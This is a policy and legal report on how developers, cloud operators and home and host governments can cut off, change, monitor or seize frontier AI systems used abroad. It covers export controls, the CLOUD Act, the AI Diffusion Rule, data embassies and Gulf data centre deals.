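# Who controls frontier AI systems deployed abroad: governments, developers and the limits of each

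## The parties, the ways a system reaches another country, and the law that applies

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable AI models of its time, together with the software through which people use it. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these systems, and customers all over the world use them. Just two countries control roughly nine-tenths of the computing power behind these systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Hospitals, banks and ministries elsewhere usually use foreign models under terms that foreigners wrote.

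Four parties share authority over a system in use abroad. The developer is the company that trains the model and sets its usage policy, the contract terms that restrict what customers may do with it. The home state is the state whose law governs the developer as a company. The host state is the state where the servers or users are, so a service that crosses a border can have two host states. The operator is whoever runs the servers, which may be the developer, a cloud company, or the customer.

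### What each party can do to a running system

A model consists of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Lawyers and engineers call physical possession of such a copy "custody", and most of what follows depends on who has it.

A party can do four things to a system once somebody is using it. It can cut the system off by closing an account, refusing to renew a software key or switching off the servers. It can change the system by replacing the weights with a new version, adding a filter that blocks certain answers, or rewriting the instructions the model receives before each conversation. It can monitor use by logging questions and answers, and it can seize the machines the system runs on.

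Companies are the ones that cut off, change and monitor AI systems, because they hold the passwords and governments seldom do. Governments have police, courts and the power to fine, so they seize machines or, far more often, order a company to use its passwords. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty from operational sovereignty. Legal sovereignty is formal control of a system, as settled by data, ownership and licensing law. Operational sovereignty is the practical ability to observe the system and act on it. A country can have extensive legal sovereignty over a hospital's AI system but almost no operational sovereignty.

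### One hospital, four ways to run the same model

Suppose a hospital in Toronto uses an American developer's model to summarise patient records. The United States is the home state and Canada, where the doctors and patients are, is the host state. The hospital could get the model in any of these ways:

- **US hosting.** The model runs on the developer's own servers in the United States and the hospital reaches it over the internet. This is hosted access: the customer uses the model while the weights stay on the operator's servers.
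- **Canadian hosting.** The hospital again has hosted access, but an American cloud company runs the model in its data centre in Canada, under a licence from the developer.
- **Closed copy.** The developer installs a locked copy of the weights on the hospital's own servers. The copy needs a software key, which the developer renews once a year.
- **Open weights.** The developer has published the weights for anyone to download, and the hospital runs them on its own servers.

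The table shows what each party can do in each case. The two middle rows depend heavily on contract terms, which vary.

| | Developer | Operator | United States (home state) | Canada (host state) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US hosting** | Cut off, change, watch | The developer itself: the same | Order the developer to do any of these; seize the servers | Order the hospital to stop; set conditions for selling in Canada |
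| **Canadian hosting** | Withdraw the licence; withhold new versions | Cloud company: cut off, change, watch | Order either company to act; no seizure without Canada's consent | Seize the servers; order the cloud company's Canadian business or the hospital to act |
| **Closed copy** | Withhold the next key and new versions | Hospital: cut off, watch, change the settings | Forbid the developer to send keys or new versions | Seize the servers; order the hospital to act |
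| **Open weights** | Nothing to this copy | Hospital: cut off, watch, change anything | Nothing to this copy | Seize the servers; order the hospital to act |

With US hosting, the developer keeps the list of accounts, the weights and the logs, so it can end the hospital's access within minutes or put a different version behind the same web address. The developer is also the operator, so the second cell repeats the first. The US government can order the company to do any of this, and it can seize the servers because they are on American soil. Canada has no server to seize, but it can forbid the hospital to use the service or attach conditions to selling in Canada. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on AI at the point of use, lists the conditions a regulator could require today, including identity checks on customers, output filters, rate limits and an off-switch. Such rules bind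 a foreign company only if it sells into the country or operates there. If the developer finds the conditions too heavy, it can leave, and the hospital loses the model.

When the model is hosted in Canada, its weights are in a building that Canadian police can enter. The cloud company has custody of them. It can stop the model, add filters, log its use and even retrain the weights, though a licence would normally forbid retraining. The developer has less direct control. It can withhold new versions or withdraw the licence, which obliges the cloud company to switch the model off, but it can reach the running system or see the hospital's questions only if the contract gives it a connection. The American government's control hardly weakens, because both companies are American and an order to either at its headquarters takes effect in Canada. It loses only the power of seizure, which Canada gains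 along with the power to give orders to the cloud company's local staff. But if the weights are encrypted and the keys are in the United States, Canadian officials could seize the hardware without being able to read the weights.

The closed copy makes the hospital the operator. It can turn the model off, keep its own logs and adjust the settings, but the lock prevents it from altering the weights. If the hospital keeps the servers off the internet, the developer can neither see nor reach the copy, and can only withhold the next key or the next version. In 2026 there was a dispute over what a developer could still do to a model after installing it on the US military's closed network. The US government can forbid the developer to send the next key, and the model then stops when the old one expires. Without an expiring key, the hospital could keep using its current version indefinitely, though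 it would fall behind newer ones. Canadian authorities can physically reach the servers and can give the hospital orders as they can any hospital.

Once a model's weights are open, the developer and its government lose control of the copies already released. The usage policy remains in the licence, but the developer would have to sue to enforce it. The hospital can modify the model however it likes, including training away its refusals. The US government can still try to stop the developer's next release. The developer's nationality matters less here than anywhere else in the table. The row would be the same for a Chinese developer's published model, with the Chinese government in place of the US government.

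Open-weight models still need machines to run on. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026 as an open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, the hospital would need 2.8 terabytes of fast memory just to load the model. Few hospitals own that much, and one that rents it from an American cloud company again depends on an operator and that operator's government. Woodward and Rogoyski still recommend open weights as a hedge for states without a frontier developer, although they judge the hedge more politically exposed than people commonly assume. In their view, such states can realistically control where models run, how their institutions deploy them and what happens to the data. Almost none of these states can train models at the leaders' pace.

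### Override in two directions

An override is a state act that makes a company permit what its usage policy forbids, or stop what its policy allows. Both can happen to the Toronto hospital. If the developer's policy bars the model from deciding, without a doctor, which patients get an intensive care bed, a government that wanted the model to do this in an emergency would have to compel the developer to supply it for that use. If the developer accepts everything the hospital does, but the American government decides that nobody outside the United States should have the model, the government would compel the developer to stop supplying it.

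A government can compel a company to stop supplying a system much more easily than it can compel the company to keep supplying it. Stopping takes a single action, and the government can check the result by trying to log in. Continued supply requires ongoing work from people who object to it. Engineers have to remove a filter, keep the service running and perhaps retrain the model, and they can do all of this slowly or badly. A government that holds the weights depends less on these engineers, which is one reason for a military customer to prefer a copy on its own network. So in any row of the table, a party's power to cut a system off is little evidence that it can keep the system running. With US hosting, for example, Canada can end the hospital's use tomorrow by ordering the hospital to stop, but it cannot restore service if the developer has switched the model off.

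Both the home state and the host state can attempt either kind of override, and their orders can conflict. For example, the United States could order a cloud company to cut the hospital off while Canada orders the same company to keep serving patients.

### Making law for conduct abroad, and enforcing it

International law has separate rules for making law and enforcing it, and it gives states far more freedom to make it. *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth)* (Dodge, 2018) explains these rules. Dodge helped draft the Restatement, which is the American Law Institute's summary of US foreign relations law. A state may make law for conduct anywhere in the world if it has a "genuine connection" to the matter. The usual connections are that the conduct takes place on its territory or has effects there, that the person acting or the person harmed is its national,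 or that the conduct threatens its security. For a few offences, any state may make law.

Under these rules, the United States may regulate what an American company does for a hospital in Toronto, and Canada may regulate the same service because the patients are there, without either law overriding the other. An earlier edition of the Restatement said that a state must consider in each case whether applying its law abroad is reasonable. Dodge reports that the drafters dropped this requirement because they found that state practice did not support it.

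A state may not enforce its laws in another state's territory, for example by sending officers to search, seize or arrest, unless that state consents. This is why the table lists Canada as the only state that can seize the Canadian data centre. The American export rules partly reflect this principle. They require US officials who investigate abroad to act "with due care" and, "to the extent possible", in line with the host country's laws.

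A government that wants something done abroad therefore looks for a person or company it can reach at home. Dodge's example is *United States v. Microsoft*, in which the US government demanded data that Microsoft stored in Ireland. He argues that the enforcement took place in the United States, where Microsoft received the order. He treats it as conclusive that none of the foreign governments that filed briefs in the case, including Ireland, described the warrant as enforcement abroad. That infers a lot from their silence, and Dodge was defending a text he had helped to write. For a company, the legal argument is secondary because its home courts can reach its headquarters, bank accounts and directors, so it will normally obey them.

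Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, call an operator of this kind a jurisdictional hook. They tried to count these hooks using public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by investment value, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing power. The estimate is rough, since they could not identify an operator for about half the projects, but it shows how a country can pay for data centres on its own soil while another government can give orders to the people who run them. The researchers caution that control requires enforcement power and the company's cooperation as well as a claim of jurisdiction.

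Host states can also use legal hooks to influence a foreign company, if it has something to lose there. A cloud company with a Canadian subsidiary and Canadian contracts has reason to comply with the Canadian government's demands, but a developer with no office, staff or revenue in Canada has little reason to.

### US export control in plain terms

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. The United States has the most developed system for applying them to AI. It is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the President to control exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy and assigns most of the work to the Secretary of Commerce. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration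 Regulations.

The regulations cover "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. Technology includes information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers all items in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are in the world, and some foreign-made items that contain American components or come from American technology. An item within that scope needs a licence only if a further rule about the particular item, destination, user or use requires one.

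Three kinds of transfer count:

- An **export** is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Sending weights to a server in Canada is one.
- A **reexport** is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, such as moving those weights on from Canada to Brazil. American law follows the item, so the sender may need an American licence even if no American takes part.
- A **deemed export** is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats an engineer from India who reads controlled technology in a California office as if the company had sent it to India. Permanent residents and certain protected persons, refugees for example, do not count as foreign.

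A licence can carry conditions, and the Commerce Department can suspend or revoke it. The specific powers that Congress listed in the Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2018) title, are to list items, require licences, inspect, seize and prohibit. None of them lets the government make a company sell. Export control can therefore force a developer to stop supplying a system, but a government that wants to compel supply needs another law.

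The rules fit some of the hospital's arrangements better than others. Canadian hosting and the closed copy both involve an export of weights, whether or not a licence is required at the time. If the government imposes a licence requirement after delivery, the copy already in Toronto stays where it is, but each later software key falls under the new requirement, even one that only renews the old permission. This is the legal basis for the narrow opening in the table's closed-copy row. The regulations do not cover open weights, because they exclude published software and information.

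Export controls are hard to apply to a system hosted in the US, because nothing resembling a shipment takes place. In an advisory opinion on cloud computing (BIS, 2009), the bureau told a company that providing computing capacity is not itself subject to the regulations, and that the provider need not ask customers their nationality. The exception is a provider that knows its service will directly help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with software that foreigners use on an American server without downloading it. It concluded that "there is no export of software" but allowed that there might be an export of technology. A government that objects to a model's answers could rely on this, because instructions for building a controlled item could be technology even when the program that wrote them never left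 the country. BIS gave both opinions to particular companies on particular facts, years before anyone sold access to a large language model.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues that export rules are hard to apply to hosted models because they were developed for separate transfers of an identifiable thing from one party to another, whereas a hosted model is a service that anyone can call at any time. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, argues that a control on the weights alone would not cover ordinary foreign users, who never receive them, but would cover the developer's own foreign employees through the deemed export rule. He also doubts that remote use is an export. That question became urgent in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from two models.

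The bureau normally changes its rules by publishing them, with a period for comment. It can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. The Act allows the department to inform persons "individually by specific notice" that they need a licence. According to BIS (2024), in guidance for exporters, each letter specifies the items or activities it covers, how the bureau will judge applications and how to apply. Ignoring a letter breaks the regulations, just as ignoring a published rule does. Wilful violations carry a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty for each violation is up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the department can also bar the company from exporting.

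The bureau sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, before it published its 7 October rule on chip exports to China. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported a trade lawyer's complaint that the items in these letters appear on no control list and do not get equal treatment. A company has few legal means to challenge a letter, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from the general statute on administrative procedure, including its notice and comment requirements and the provisions companies ordinarily use to take an agency to court.

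## 2018 to 2025: home-state law and company policy reach customers abroad

Governments that wanted to control computing abroad targeted data and chips, as BIS did in its 2022 letters to chip companies. From January 2025 the United States also tried to control model weights. In 2026 the law firm HSF Kramer described earlier export controls as concerned mostly with semiconductors, hardware and access to computing power. Companies normally decided whether a particular foreign customer could log in to a hosted service. No treaty laid down this division, but officials and executives followed it. The American rule on weights deliberately excluded hosted access, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* in September 2025 that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers".

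### The Microsoft warrant and the CLOUD Act

The rules on data grew out of a drug case. In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to provide the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It argued that a warrant under the Stored Communications Act of 1986 had no force there. The emails were in Ireland only because Microsoft stored mail near the country a customer entered when signing up, which it did not verify. Its American staff could retrieve them from the United States.

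A district judge sided with the prosecutors in 2014, but the federal appeals court in New York reversed her in July 2016. The appeals court reasoned that the 1986 Act protects users' privacy, that the invasion of privacy would happen where Microsoft collected the emails, and that Congress had not indicated that the statute should apply abroad. After the ruling, prosecutors' access to emails depended on where a company stored them, so a suspect in New York could put his out of reach by claiming to live in Dublin.

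The government appealed, and Dodge used the case to argue that enforcement takes place where the company receives the order. The Supreme Court never settled the point. On 23 March 2018, a month after the hearing, President Trump signed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. Prosecutors got a new warrant under it, and in April the Court declared the old dispute moot. Microsoft had supported the bill, which replaced years of litigation with a clear rule.

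Under the Act, a provider must disclose the communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. The phrase was already familiar to lawyers from the rules on producing documents in American civil suits. Possession and custody cover data on the provider's own machines. Control covers data that somebody else holds but the provider can obtain. American courts disagree about whether control requires a legal right to obtain the data or only the practical ability to do so, but a parent company with administrator access to its subsidiary's servers will often meet either test, wherever the servers are.

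The Act did not lower the standard for getting the data. Prosecutors still need a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause, to get the content of emails. The Act deals only with disclosure, so no one can use it to make a provider switch off a service.

The law's effect on the Toronto hospital depends on who keeps the logs. If an American company hosts the model, a warrant could cover the doctors' questions and the model's answers, even if the servers moved from Virginia to Ontario. Encryption protects stored files if only the hospital has the keys, but the model ordinarily has to process questions in readable form. If the hospital runs a closed copy on its own machines, the developer has no logs to disclose.

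One of the two ways a provider can contest an order is a special motion, created by the Act, to quash or modify the demand. The provider must file it within 14 days and must reasonably believe that the customer is neither an American nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The judge then weighs both countries' interests, the penalties the provider would face abroad, the customer's and the provider's ties to the United States, and whether investigators could get the evidence in time by other means.

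Few foreign customers benefit from this motion, because a government qualifies only if it has signed an executive agreement with the United States under the Act and gives providers similar rights in its own courts. By 2025 only the United Kingdom and Australia had such agreements in force; France and Canada had none. A provider served with a warrant for a French customer's data therefore could not use the motion, though it could still challenge the warrant as too broad or ask the court to consider French interests under older case law, which the Act left untouched.

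### Microsoft's answer to the French Senate

The French Senate's *Convocation* (2025) lists Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, as a witness on 10 June in an inquiry into public procurement and its effect on the French economy. The trade publication PPC Land reports that a senator asked Carniaux, who was under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's explicit agreement. He said that he could not, but that it had never happened.

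A provider can ask a judge to quash an American injunction, so the French AI news site ActuIA overstated the position a little when it concluded that Microsoft "cannot oppose" one. If the challenge fails, the company has to comply, and no contract with a French ministry can release it from that duty. Carniaux was describing the law as it had stood for seven years. His answer made news because many customers had assumed that storing data in a European data centre protected it from American law, and Microsoft, which sold the storage, declined to promise that.

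The hearing dealt with secrecy, but customers abroad also have to worry about losing service. A supplier that can never be made to disclose a customer's files may still be told to stop serving that customer. French politicians were already asking about dependence more broadly by May 2026, when a National Assembly inquiry into "structural dependencies" in digital technology called in the French heads of the big American companies, as the French National Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records.

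### Services withdrawn in 2025

On 6 February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague in response to its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The order named the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Such sanctions freeze a person's assets and forbid Americans and American companies to provide him with funds, goods or services. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Court staff told the agency that Microsoft had cancelled his address.

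Smith disputed the story in June, saying that Microsoft had at no point ceased or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and it declined to explain that process further. It did not deny that Khan had lost his account. It remains unclear who closed the account and whether Microsoft required the court to do it.

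The cause was an act of Microsoft's home state, the United States. Microsoft's own terms gave it no reason to stop serving a prosecutor, and the Netherlands, where the court sits, wanted the court to function. This was therefore the kind of override that makes a company stop doing something its policy allows, although the order never mentioned email and restricted Microsoft only by forbidding dealings with one man. Two weeks before the report, Microsoft had promised European customers that it would go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. A person named in a sanction could lose his account without any such order being issued.

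In the Israeli case, Microsoft acted on its own rules. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm, and said that its standard terms prohibit this type of use. On 25 September Smith told employees that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit within Israel's defence ministry.

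The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which reproduces parts of the Guardian's report, identifies the customer as Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, and says the services it lost included cloud storage and AI. WN Hub's *Microsoft has "ceased and disabled" certain services to Israel's Ministry of Defence* (2025) reports that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft kept its other Israeli business, and Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) reports that its cybersecurity services to Israel continued.

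The Israeli military did not answer the Guardian's request for comment, so the public account of what the unit stored comes from the newspaper's sources and from Microsoft. Microsoft's account is limited because, according to Smith, its investigators used the company's own business records and did not open the customer's content, out of respect for its privacy. An operator can technically monitor activity on its servers, but Microsoft had promised customers not to do so in this way, and it learned of the alleged breach from a newspaper.

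Smith presented the decision as enforcement of Microsoft's terms and cited no government order. Dutch authorities could have seized the servers in the Netherlands, and the United States could have ordered Microsoft to stop or perhaps pressed it to continue, but Microsoft acted first. It is unclear how much the unit lost, because intelligence sources told the Guardian that it planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment. Storage is easy to buy elsewhere, but a frontier model is harder to replace once a customer has built its work around it.

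Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, went further in the same month and barred customers based on who owns them. Companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already could not use its commercial services, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes, but some had got round this through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, extended the bar to any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. That includes any entity in which companies from those regions hold more than 50 per cent, directly or through intermediaries.

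Anthropic gave two main reasons. Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and the company cannot easily refuse, even if its staff want to. Such a company could also use Claude to improve rival models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Financial Times, cited by The Decoder, expected that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected. An Anthropic executive told the same newspaper that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The ownership test was new, but Dawn reports that ChatGPT was already unavailable in China, so Semafor cannot be right that this was the first time an American AI company had limited sales there.

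This restriction was company policy, since no American rule then in force required a developer to refuse hosted access to a customer merely for having a Chinese parent. Yet Anthropic defended it as a government might, writing that responsible companies should ensure that transformative technologies serve "US and allied strategic interests" and calling for strong export controls in the same notice. A state has less need to issue an order when a company already excludes the people the state would like to exclude. An affected customer could fairly object that the ownership test ignores conduct. A Chinese-owned game studio in Singapore loses access on the same terms as a military contractor, and neither the studio nor the government of Singapore has anywhere to appeal.

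### The AI Diffusion Rule

By then the US government had written its own rule for advanced AI abroad and stopped enforcing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It extended licence requirements for advanced chips, which had covered only certain countries, to the whole world, with exceptions. It also created a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, the first in American law according to the law firm Steptoe.

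A model's weights fell under the control if the developer had not published them and had used at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations to train the model. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing data. The bureau used computing power as a stand-in for capability because, for a given model design, more training computation generally produces a better model. Developers also fix their computing budget before they start, so they would know early whether they needed a licence. The bureau accepted that better measures might appear. One reason to want them, which the bureau itself noted, is that the leading developers' private algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computation.

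Two exceptions kept the control close to the frontier. The first exempted published weights, because the bureau judged that for the time being the benefits of open models outweighed their risks, and it knew of no open model above the threshold. A developer could also build on an open model with a limited amount of extra training without coming under the control. The second exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, on the reasoning that nobody would steal a model when they could download a better one. As open models improved, including Chinese ones, more closed models would therefore have become exempt.

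The bureau controlled the weights and left access alone partly because somebody who has the weights can more easily remove the safeguards a developer builds into its service to stop the model from helping with, say, a chemical weapon. Another reason was that a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere at once, so a single theft could be irreversible. The rule imposed "no new restrictions" on customers who use a model through an app or a programming interface. The bureau presented this as one of the rule's benefits, since people everywhere could go on using the best models while the weights stayed in secure places.

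The rule divided countries into three groups and treated each differently. The first was the United States and 18 partners, including Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. The third was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. All other countries were in the second group, so Israel, India, Poland and Switzerland were in the same group as Kenya.

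| Destination | Advanced chips | Closed weights above the threshold | Use over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eighteen partners** | No licence, if the buyer certifies how it will use them | No licence, if the holder meets security conditions | No new restriction |
| **Most other countries** | Small orders without a licence, larger ones up to a national quota | Licence needed, normally refused | No new restriction |
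| **Macau and arms-embargoed countries** | Licence needed, normally refused | Licence needed, normally refused | No new restriction |

The quota for a country in the middle group was 790 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip power, in total from 2025 to 2027. That is roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government could double its quota by giving the United States security assurances, and vetted data centre companies could get much more. The bureau set these companies' allowances about a year behind the size of the clusters it expected the largest models to need.

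A company's nationality counted as well as its location. A business headquartered in a partner country could store controlled weights in most of the world if it met the security conditions, while the Canadian subsidiary of a Kenyan company could not use the exception even in Canada. Anthropic's ownership test later in the year was similar.

The hospital in Toronto could still have obtained a copy of the closed model without a licence, provided it secured its servers to the bureau's standard. A hospital in Nairobi that asked for the same copy would have faced a presumption of refusal, though it could still have used the model over the internet or through an American cloud company's secure data centre in Kenya. The rule left most countries free to rent frontier models, which gives them only weak control, but made it very hard for their own institutions to hold one.

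The rule also applied to models that Americans had no part in training. Under the operative text, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), American law would cover weights above the threshold if a foreign plant produced them and the plant, or a "major component" of it, was an advanced chip or computer subject to the American regulations. In effect, the data centre is the plant, the chips are its components, and the weights are the product. If a Brazilian company trained a closed model in São Paulo on Nvidia chips, it would need an American licence to send the weights to Argentina, or even to another Brazilian company.

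The bureau argued that the risk was the same wherever the training took place. It added that nobody could train at that scale without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. The threat to national security fits this case best among the grounds Dodge lists for making law abroad, because it doesn't require the company or its conduct to be American. In practice, the bureau would have had power over the Brazilian developer because the developer needed to buy more chips.

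The weights control did not apply to deemed exports to employees of companies from the United States or the partner countries, so a developer in California could let an Indian engineer work on its weights without a licence. The bureau gave American cloud companies no such exemption and warned them that, if they helped a customer from outside the partner group train a model above the threshold, they should ask whether the customer meant to export the weights, and then either apply for the licence or tell the customer to do so.

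### A rule that stayed on the books

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with its main provisions until 15 May. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security called the requirements burdensome and objected that they downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The bureau said it would publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and issue a replacement later.

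Many reports repeated the headline's claim. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* said that the department had rescinded the rule that day. The department's web page encouraged the mistake by saying that it had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF of the same release said that it had "initiated" one. Only the PDF's wording was accurate, because an agency has to make a new rule to repeal an old one.

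The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) that the Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect". The Commerce Department had told GAO that the text would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished the repeal. GAO also found that the blanket refusal to enforce was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

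The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule, since the government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute and a later administration might take a different view. A company that sent controlled weights abroad in this period could rely on a press release, which is weaker protection than a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the bureau formally rescinded the rule, including its control on weights, with effect from 19 November 2026.

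## 2017 to 2025: data centres on foreign soil, and how they differ from territory

Many governments wanted more than the rented access to frontier models that the Diffusion Rule would have left them. The Gulf states wanted the machines on their own soil, while Estonia wanted a safe copy of its state records in another country. From 2017 onwards, governments and companies made agreements that put one country's data or machines inside another country. Control under such an agreement depends on who owns the building, who runs the machines, who holds the weights or data, whose law applies and who can end the deal, and these are often different parties.

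The terms for these agreements, such as "data embassy", "sovereign cloud" and "national AI campus", come from the language of territory. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) quotes a definition of territorial sovereignty as the exercise of power over a portion of geographic space. It links this definition to some of the earliest ideas of digital sovereignty, which concerned control of data moving within and between territories.

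### Estonia's room in Luxembourg

Estonia runs much of its government online and wanted its essential data and systems to survive a cyberattack or another crisis at home. On 20 June 2017 it signed a treaty in which Luxembourg agreed to provide a room in a data centre. According to e-Estonia's *Data Embassy*, the Estonian state's own account, the site can run the most critical government services as well as store backups.

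The treaty's text is in the *Projet de loi* (2017) of Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés, the bill by which parliament approved it. Luxembourg provides the room and charges rent, and Estonia owns the equipment and software licences. No Luxembourg official, including a judge or a police officer, may enter without approval from Estonia's representative, although Luxembourg may presume approval in a fire or similar emergency. The equipment is immune from every form of legal process, and everything stored on it counts as Estonian state archives, which no Luxembourg court can search or seize. Luxembourg must also give the room the same protection as its own.

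International and European Union law govern the treaty, with Luxembourg's law filling the gaps, and three arbitrators settle disputes. Either state can withdraw with 24 months' written notice. Luxembourg must then hand the data to Estonia's authorised representative and nobody else. If it cannot identify that person, it must protect the data as it would its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia comes forward. That clause would matter most if Estonia were occupied and two parties claimed to speak for it.

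The name "data embassy" is a little misleading. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the site is not an embassy in law and that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty on embassies, does not apply to it. People who work there get no immunity. Estonia could have argued that the Convention protected a server rack anyway, but it "didn't want to be the first to go to court" over the question, according to the Estonian lawyer Laura Kask, quoted in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. Monaco opened its own e-embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

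The two states wrote the treaty before anyone sold access to a large language model, but it covers any data and systems Estonia stores in the room, which would include a model's weights. If Estonia installed a closed copy of an American model there, Luxembourg's police could not search or seize it, but the American developer could still disable it by letting the software key expire.

### Microsoft, G42 and an agreement between companies

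In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI and data centre company in Abu Dhabi overseen by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board (Associated Press, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42*, 2024). Microsoft (2024) announced at the same time that an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" would govern the two companies' work on security and compliance.

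Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between Microsoft and G42. The American and Emirati governments advised on it and received assurances through it, but did not become parties. Both companies promised to follow American and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI. G42 therefore accepted American trade rules in its own country in exchange for money and technology. The American government did not have to claim new power over an Emirati company, because Microsoft had agreed to hold G42 to its promises.

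The partnership has since grown. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and the end of 2029. In late 2025 it agreed to a 200-megawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, which was under construction in September 2026. Microsoft or G42 can leave on the terms the contract allows, and the American government can slow the project by refusing export licences for chips.

### The Abu Dhabi campus and OpenAI for Countries

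On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the UAE's leaders announced plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus. G42 leads the project. Its first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, has a budget of $30 billion. The partners announced that phase a week later and said that G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

As part of the deal for its chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The campus therefore gave the UAE machines on its own soil but narrowed its choice of suppliers. Its ambassador in Washington, quoted in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), was frank about this: "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away."

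The UAE still needed American licences for advanced chips after the Trump administration scrapped the Diffusion Rule, because older licence requirements applied to the Gulf. Capacity's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE* wrongly reported in 2025 that the restrictions had ended. In March 2026, Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* described Nvidia's export licences for the UAE and Saudi Arabia as "hard-won". The first chips had arrived by May 2026, and an American chip rule of November 2026 included further provisions for the UAE.

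Progress on the site is easier to confirm than progress on the contracts. In August 2026 an executive at Khazna, the G42 data centre subsidiary developing the buildings, told the Khaleej Times that it had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and would hand over capacity to customers that year (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). A month later, *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, cited people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI, the campus's intended first tenant, had still not signed a lease. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress. If no lease exists, nobody outside the companies can say who will hold which model weights in Abu Dhabi.

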